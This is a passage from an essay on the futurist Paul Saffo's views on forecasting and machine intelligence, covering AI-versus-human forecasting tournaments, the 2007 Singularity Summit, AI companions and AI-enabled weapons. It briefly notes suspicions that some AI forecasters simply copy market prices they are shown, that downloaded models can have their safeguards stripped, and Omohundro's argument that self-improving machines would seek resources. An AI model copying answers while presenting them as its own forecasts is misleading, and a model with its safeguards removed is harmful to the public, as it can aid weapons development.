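Saffo was right that most people care more about that question. But no event could clearly prove a forecaster wrong about it, so it doesn't fit his own procedure well. Tetlock proposed splitting it into many small questions, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear weapon or fire on a South Korean ship. The more yes answers there are, the more likely things are to end badly. This resembles Saffo's idea of interlocking weak signals and has the same risk of double counting, because one decision in Pyongyang could cause several of those events.

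### Saffo's change of mind about machine forecasters

In 2008 the online magazine Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about, and Saffo chose the future of his own profession. When he started out, he and other forecasters assumed that software might take the jobs of economists and financial analysts but could not do the core work of qualitative forecasting. "I was mistaken", he wrote. He now expected that the best forecasters would soon be machines, which he called "prediction engines".

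As evidence, Saffo cited banks' growing reliance on quantitative analysis, governments' use of software to scan for early signs of change, and the huge amounts of data coming from sensors and social websites. He also cited online prediction markets, which already combined people and computers. He thought such hybrids were a temporary stage, like the human "computers" who did long calculations by hand before electronic machines replaced them.

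The essay is a fairly good example of his rule. Many small signs led him to give up an opinion that was comfortable for someone in his job. But the signs were not independent, since nearly all of them came from cheaper computing. He also doesn't describe trying to disprove the old opinion or test the new one. He gave no date and called it "a sure bet" that the machines would do far better than people. By his own definition this is a prediction, and he doesn't seem to have held it weakly.

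### AI systems against expert forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has tested Saffo's prediction in six tournaments since 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus had 173 AI systems, or bots, forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using the other questions and compared their combined forecasts with the Pros' combined forecasts. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

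| Tournament | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A test with about a hundred questions can miss a small difference. But the 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so even at the lower end, the Pros' lead was about a quarter of what it had been in Q2 2025. The best individual forecasters are still human, and Pros took the top four places in the summer. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The extra bots were weaker, and many bots probably use the same few models and news services, so their forecasts are far from independent.

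ForecastBench, the other main test, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. A forecaster would get roughly the model's score by always giving 68% to what then happened, and the superforecasters' score by always giving it 72%. The institute expected the models to catch up in late 2026.

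They did so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the newer questions, but it admits that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the markets. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

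These are serious objections to ForecastBench, but they don't explain the Metaculus results, where the Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same months. Good Judgment had defended itself by citing the Pros' large leads, which almost disappeared in 2026.

Good Judgment's best evidence is about when to ignore news. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. An AI system that follows market prices would have shifted with the markets. The example also shows a limit of Saffo's rule, since a forecaster who holds an opinion too weakly will drop it at every headline. Good Judgment's other example, the Fed's rate cut in September 2025, matters less. Its forecasters were at 100%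 while the market was in the low 90s, but the Brier scores for 100% and 92% differ by only 0.0064.

Results from economics and finance look similar. A model at the Czech central bank forecast quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's economists (EconoTimes, *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts*, 2026). In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (2026), Roberts found that a startup's AI beat analysts' earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. That is far better than chance, but most large American companies report earnings above the analysts' average estimate, so a forecaster could often win by guessing a little higher.

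AI systems have therefore roughly caught up with the best people on questions that have a clear answer within months, but they are not yet "far better", as Saffo expected them to be. Answering such questions is also what Saffo calls prediction, whereas his clients want to know what could happen over three to ten years and what they can do about it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, makes a similar point about forecasting in general. He thinks the probability of a single outcome is of little use to decision-makers, who also need to know what would make it more or less likely.

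That calls for conditional forecasts, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts he spoke to think the systems are improving but are still behind the best superforecasters.

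Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like superforecasters, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it did. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but forecasters who err in the same direction every year should suspect their method.

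## What Saffo said about machine intelligence, from the 2007 summit to 2025

Saffo gave a talk called "Machines of Loving Grace: Anticipating Advanced AI" at the second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September 2007. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that worked on making advanced AI safe, ran the event and invited 17 speakers. Its director, Emerson (2007), billed Saffo as a "leading technology forecaster" in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. Bailey (2007) put the audience at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. Omohundro (2007), who also spoke at the summit, put it at about 1,000 in *The Singularity Summit 2007*.

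### The talk and the poem

The organisers put audio of the talks online, but the written record of Saffo's consists of two short posts by people who heard it. The fuller one is from the Long Now Foundation, a friendly source because Saffo was on its board (Long Now, 2007). Its writer had gone to hear what lay ahead as technology sped up, but Saffo instead pointed out that artists and poets overwhelmingly portray the technological future as bad. He warned that if people can only imagine an awful future, they will get one.

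He then read aloud Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", the one piece he could find that shows a world run by computers in a good light. In it, animals and computers live in harmony, and people no longer have to work and return to nature under the machines' care. The other post, Reason's *A Thought From the Singularity Summit*, contains the poem but nothing else about the talk. Neither post covers Saffo's panel discussion with Neil Jacobstein, who ran the AI company Teknowledge, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

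The talk seems to have made little impression. Bailey discussed about ten speakers in his column on the summit but left Saffo out. In *Essays*, Saffo leaves the talk off a list of his own work that goes back to 1986.

Long Now's writer correctly dated the poem to 1967, while Reason's dated it to 1968. According to American Dust's Brautigan bibliography, *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*, the collection with that title came out in April 1967 in an edition of 1,500 free copies. The later date probably comes from a volume of selected poems that reprinted the poem and that Rad Geek People's Daily dates to 1968.

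Brautigan was probably not programming computers with punch cards when he wrote the poem, though Long Now's writer guessed that he was. He spent ten days in January 1967 as poet-in-residence at the California Institute of Technology, where he wrote another poem in the collection on a rainy day: "I don't care how God-damn smart / these guys are: I'm bored."

Not everyone finds the poem hopeful. *All Watched Over By Machines Of Loving Grace?* (2012), a student paper for a university seminar, links the poem to *The Matrix*, a film in which machines farm people. The poem allows both readings because "watched over" can mean either cared for or guarded.

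Saffo could have found clearer examples. In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", machines run the world economy for everyone's benefit, and from 1987 Iain M. Banks wrote novels about a contented society cared for by superintelligent machines. Saffo was probably right that gloomy depictions outnumber cheerful ones, but cheerful ones were not that rare.

### Can pictures of the future bring it about?

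Neither post explains how imagining an awful future would cause one. The steps are fairly clear for hopeful pictures. People see a picture of a technology, decide to build it, and use the picture to work out what it should do. The public then accepts the product because it already looks familiar. In 1987, for instance, Apple made a film about the Knowledge Navigator, an imaginary tablet computer with a talking assistant, and in 2011 it began selling phones with a talking assistant.

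Few people set out to build what they fear, so frightening pictures of a technology must influence its development in other ways. They might drive away the careful people who would have built it well. They might also start a race, if people conclude that somebody will build it anyway and that it had better be them.

The physicist Leo Szilard is a good example because a grim vision of the future influenced him in two opposite ways. In 1932 he read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war. When he thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, he already knew what it might lead to, and he assigned his patent to the British navy to keep it secret. But in 1939 he helped persuade the American government to start work on a bomb, because he feared Germany would get one first.

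Grim pictures can also work as warnings. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether that could happen, learned that it could, and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later.

All of this is anecdotal, and people tend to remember the pictures that came true. Flying cars have been pictured favorably for decades and are still not an ordinary way to travel. Saffo's warning is most defensible as a warning against having "only" grim pictures. Warnings tell people what to avoid but not what to build, so a society with nothing but warnings has no goal. That is a reason to add hopeful pictures, but not to have fewer grim ones. For much the same reason, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote a 2024 essay about how well a future with AI could go,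 borrowing the poem's title.

Saffo's request for hopeful pictures fits awkwardly with his view that forecasters observe while futurists advocate. He could answer that if artists depict only the bad outcomes in the cone of uncertainty, people will overlook good ones they could still choose, and that pointing this out doesn't favour any one of them. But his warning that people will get the awful future they imagine is a prediction, at least as Long Now's writer worded it.

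### Goertzel's nine years

Goertzel's talk at the same summit, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", offered the kind of hopeful picture that Saffo found missing in the arts. It came with a date, 2016, which passed without a Singularity. Goertzel had used the same date in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and he kept to it in 2009, when he told that year's summit that seven years were left, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported.

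It is hard to say whether this counts against Goertzel, because his forecast depended on people really trying, and researchers were not doing so in 2007. Barney Pell, who ran a search company, told the summit that most of them avoided general AI because it was very hard and difficult to fund, according to Orban. A conditional forecast is useful if the forecaster says in advance what would meet the condition, such as a certain number of researchers or a certain budget. Otherwise, anyone can choose when the nine years begin, and a 2020 start, for example, would give Goertzel until 2029.

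Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur, told the summit that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five", and he was wrong. Kurzweil predicted they would arrive before 2030, which looks much more plausible now than it did then. Saffo gave no date in the reports of his talk, so he avoided Voss's mistake, but this also means nobody can check whether his warning was right.

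### Company for a lonely species

In 2009 Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. Saffo (2009), in *Discovery (or Creation) of Non-Human Intelligence Cures Humankind's Existential Loneliness*, chose contact with minds equal or superior to ours. He thought people believe in gods and fairies, and try to talk to their pets, because humankind is lonely. He suggested that astronomers might find someone for us to talk to, or computer scientists might create them. If one applies the logic of Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, "the arrival of strong AI in the next few decades seems inevitable", he wrote. By strong AI, he meant robots smart enough to talk to and so appealing that people would demand the right to marry them.

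This argument is surprising coming from Saffo. In 1997 he had insisted that the rate of change was not increasing, but now he began with "Accelerating change is the new normal". He had also moved close to Kurzweil's reasoning, which has a gap, since having cheaper chips doesn't mean anyone knows what program to run on them. At the 2007 summit, Yudkowsky had quoted a claim that a 1977 computer with 2007 algorithms would beat a 2007 computer with 1977 algorithms. Still, the forecast has held up better than the argument for it, because today's AI did need enormous amounts of cheap computing and people now talk to machines all day.

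The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Edge nearly the same answer for a different reason. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, began with the fact that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, which suggests that a machine with a better mind could take over that position. Saffo wrote about such machines mainly as company and discussed their power only at the end. He feared that they might lose interest in talking to us and develop aims that make no sense to us. If we are lucky, he wrote, they will treat us as pets, and if we are very unlucky, as food. Bostrom's concern has to come first, because machines that much stronger than us would decide whether to keep talking to us. Saffo's lucky outcome also resembles Brautigan's meadow, though Saffo described our place in it less flatteringly.

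### Engineers and Druids

Saffo next divided the public into "Engineers", who expect technology to solve life's problems, and "Druids", who want to go back to life before it (Clemens, 2010, *Things to Come*). He thought attitudes toward technology were hardening as they had in American party politics. With few people left in the middle, he thought, society could no longer look ahead and shape policy, a problem he called a "foresight deficit".

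Saffo (2013) developed the idea for Edge in *The Coming Fight Between Engineers And Druids*. His Engineers included transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and believers in the Singularity. He counted greens as Druids, along with Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs to scientists and others. Saffo considered both camps foolish, because Druids can't revive the past and Engineers can't build anything without hidden problems. He advised readers to notice which way they lean, because a leaning is a dangerous bias when unexamined but can become a useful intuition once they know about it.

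That is good advice, but the two camps don't fit the debate about AI, because Saffo's labels combine the question of how powerful a technology will become with the separate question of how fast to build it. Saffo wrote that when Engineers face uncertainty they hit the gas, while Druids prefer the brake. Yet many people who expect the most from AI also want to slow its development. Bailey reported that by 2007 the Singularity Institute's chief goal was to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. At the institute's summit that year, Omohundro argued that self-improving machines would seek more and more resources and might compete with people for them.

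### Afraid with AI and afraid without it

In *What Will Be The Place Of Humans In A World*, Saffo (2015) told Edge that both a world with robust AI and a world without it terrified him. By robust AI, he meant AI that is more general and autonomous than narrow AI, which handles particular tasks such as flying jets or recommending films. He feared doing without robust AI because technology had made the world too complex and fast for people to understand, let alone manage. He thought people would need "allies and agents" to avoid catastrophe.

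For this to work, AI has to remove more complexity than it adds. A system that balances a power grid simplifies work for the people who run it, but trading programs that react to one another add complexity. In May 2010 such programs helped wipe nearly a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. Prices recovered, but regulators needed months to explain what had happened. Saffo described the need for help but didn't ask whether AI would make the problem worse.

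He also expected people to give AIs legal standing long before robust AI arrived, much as an Argentine court had recently granted rights to an orangutan. Instead, general-purpose AI came first and has no such standing, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws to deny it legal personhood. Saffo was right about the feelings behind the forecast, since many people do treat chatbots as if they had minds.

Saffo thought the biggest question was what place humans would have among an exponentially growing population of autonomous machines, rather than whether superintelligence would appear. He was right that this question matters even if superintelligence never comes, because ordinary AI can still take over jobs and decisions. But the answer depends heavily on whether superintelligence appears, because what the machines can do matters far more than how many there are. A billion delivery robots would cause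 problems with jobs and traffic, while people might have no say in their place at all if Good's intelligence explosion happens.

### The 2025 essay: forecasts and provocations

In January 2025 a research centre at Elon University asked experts how AI might change what it means to be human by 2035. Saffo (2025) replied that anticipating the outcome with any precision was futile, because the change would be so vast and "the most important causal factors have yet to occur". He added that everyone predicted the horseless carriage but nobody predicted the traffic jam. According to *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007), the roboticist Rodney Brooks had used a similar example at the summit, saying that people who watched the first balloons over Paris had no basis for thinking about aircraft noise.

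The balloon is the better example because someone could have predicted that cheap cars might jam city streets, as horse-drawn carts had done long before.

Saffo then listed things to watch for in 2035. He warned that parts of the list were "intentionally misleading", to keep it short and provoke thought, but he didn't say which ones. The table shows one way to sort some of his claims.

| Claim about 2035 | Best treated as | Reason |
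|---|---|---|
| People form deeper bonds with AI companions than with family or friends | Forecast | He had written about such attachments since 2009, and surveys can check it |
| Anyone with modest technical skills can get AI able to create terrible weapons | Forecast | He gives a cause and a deadline, "well before 2035" |
| Robotic weapons vastly outnumber human fighters | Forecast | It extends a trend that was already under way |
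| An AI-generated actor wins Best Supporting Actor that year | Provocation | He had just called this kind of precision futile |
| Most people can no longer read | Provocation | Most adults who could read in 2025 will still be alive and able to |
| Cats grow closer to the robot vacuum cleaner than to their owners | Joke | Dogs, he adds, will still prefer humans |

Saffo could defend the provocations as wild cards, but he didn't label them that way, so he can disown any that fail. The list is mostly grim, with fraud, war, addiction and isolation, although he also expects brilliant digital assistants. In 2007 he had complained that artists were presenting similarly grim visions.

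### AI companions so far

Saffo expected people's bonds with AI companions to alarm psychologists. He thought children would suffer most and some adults would withdraw from society to live with video-game characters or simulations of dead relatives.

Gallup surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, so Saffo was right that such uses would spread. But about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least 26% of the sample, or about four in five of the companion users, had both. Young people also rated their in-person friendships as their strongest, and in most countries they were most likely to rate their AI companionship as middling.

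The evidence on trust supports Saffo a little more. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a study in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life. Most of the young people who had an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, but that is much less than trusting it more than all of them.

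The Imagining the Digital Future Center, which published Saffo's essay, has since asked American adults a question closer to his claim. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users had used AI for social or emotional purposes. Of these, 11% would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family, while 59% preferred friends or family. People who prefer AI therefore make up about 3% of adult internet users. Saffo never said how many people he had in mind. His forecast has roughly come true already if he meant a few, but with nine years left it is still far from true if he meant most people.

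Saffo expected in 2009 that machines would cure loneliness, but AI's effect on it is less clear. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness led them to AI or the reverse. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

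Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and when they couldn't use it, they asked other people for help. AI may therefore be making people lonelier in a more ordinary way than Saffo imagined, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague or friend.

### Dangerous capabilities in everyone's hands

Saffo's most serious forecast is about weapons. He argued that nuclear weapons have spread slowly because bomb-makers need fissile material, which is hard to get and hard to turn into a bomb. He saw no comparable limit on AI, and expected that well before 2035 anyone with modest technical skills would have access to AI that could create new biological horrors or "perhaps even a homebrew nuke".

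Saffo's own reasoning gives reason to doubt that someone could build a nuclear bomb at home with AI's help. AI can explain how to build one, but it can't supply the enriched uranium. Biology is more worrying because the materials are easier to get, although an attacker still needs equipment, laboratory practice and a way to check that the product works. Saffo treated access to a capable AI as equivalent to access to the weapon, but the main question is how much work it takes to get from one to the other.

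His argument about the spread of the AI itself is stronger. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. Once people download the model, they can remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the copies back.

Saffo thought only armies of "Anti-AIs", protective systems that fight hostile ones, could contain the danger. They would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If they had a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempted attack, independent of the others, they would stop all of 100 attempts about 90% of the time, but all of 1,000 only 37% of the time. Good defences therefore also have to reduce the number of attempts. For instance, companies that make DNA to order could check what they are making and for whom. This would provide some of the protection against biological weapons that the scarcity of uranium provides against nuclear ones.
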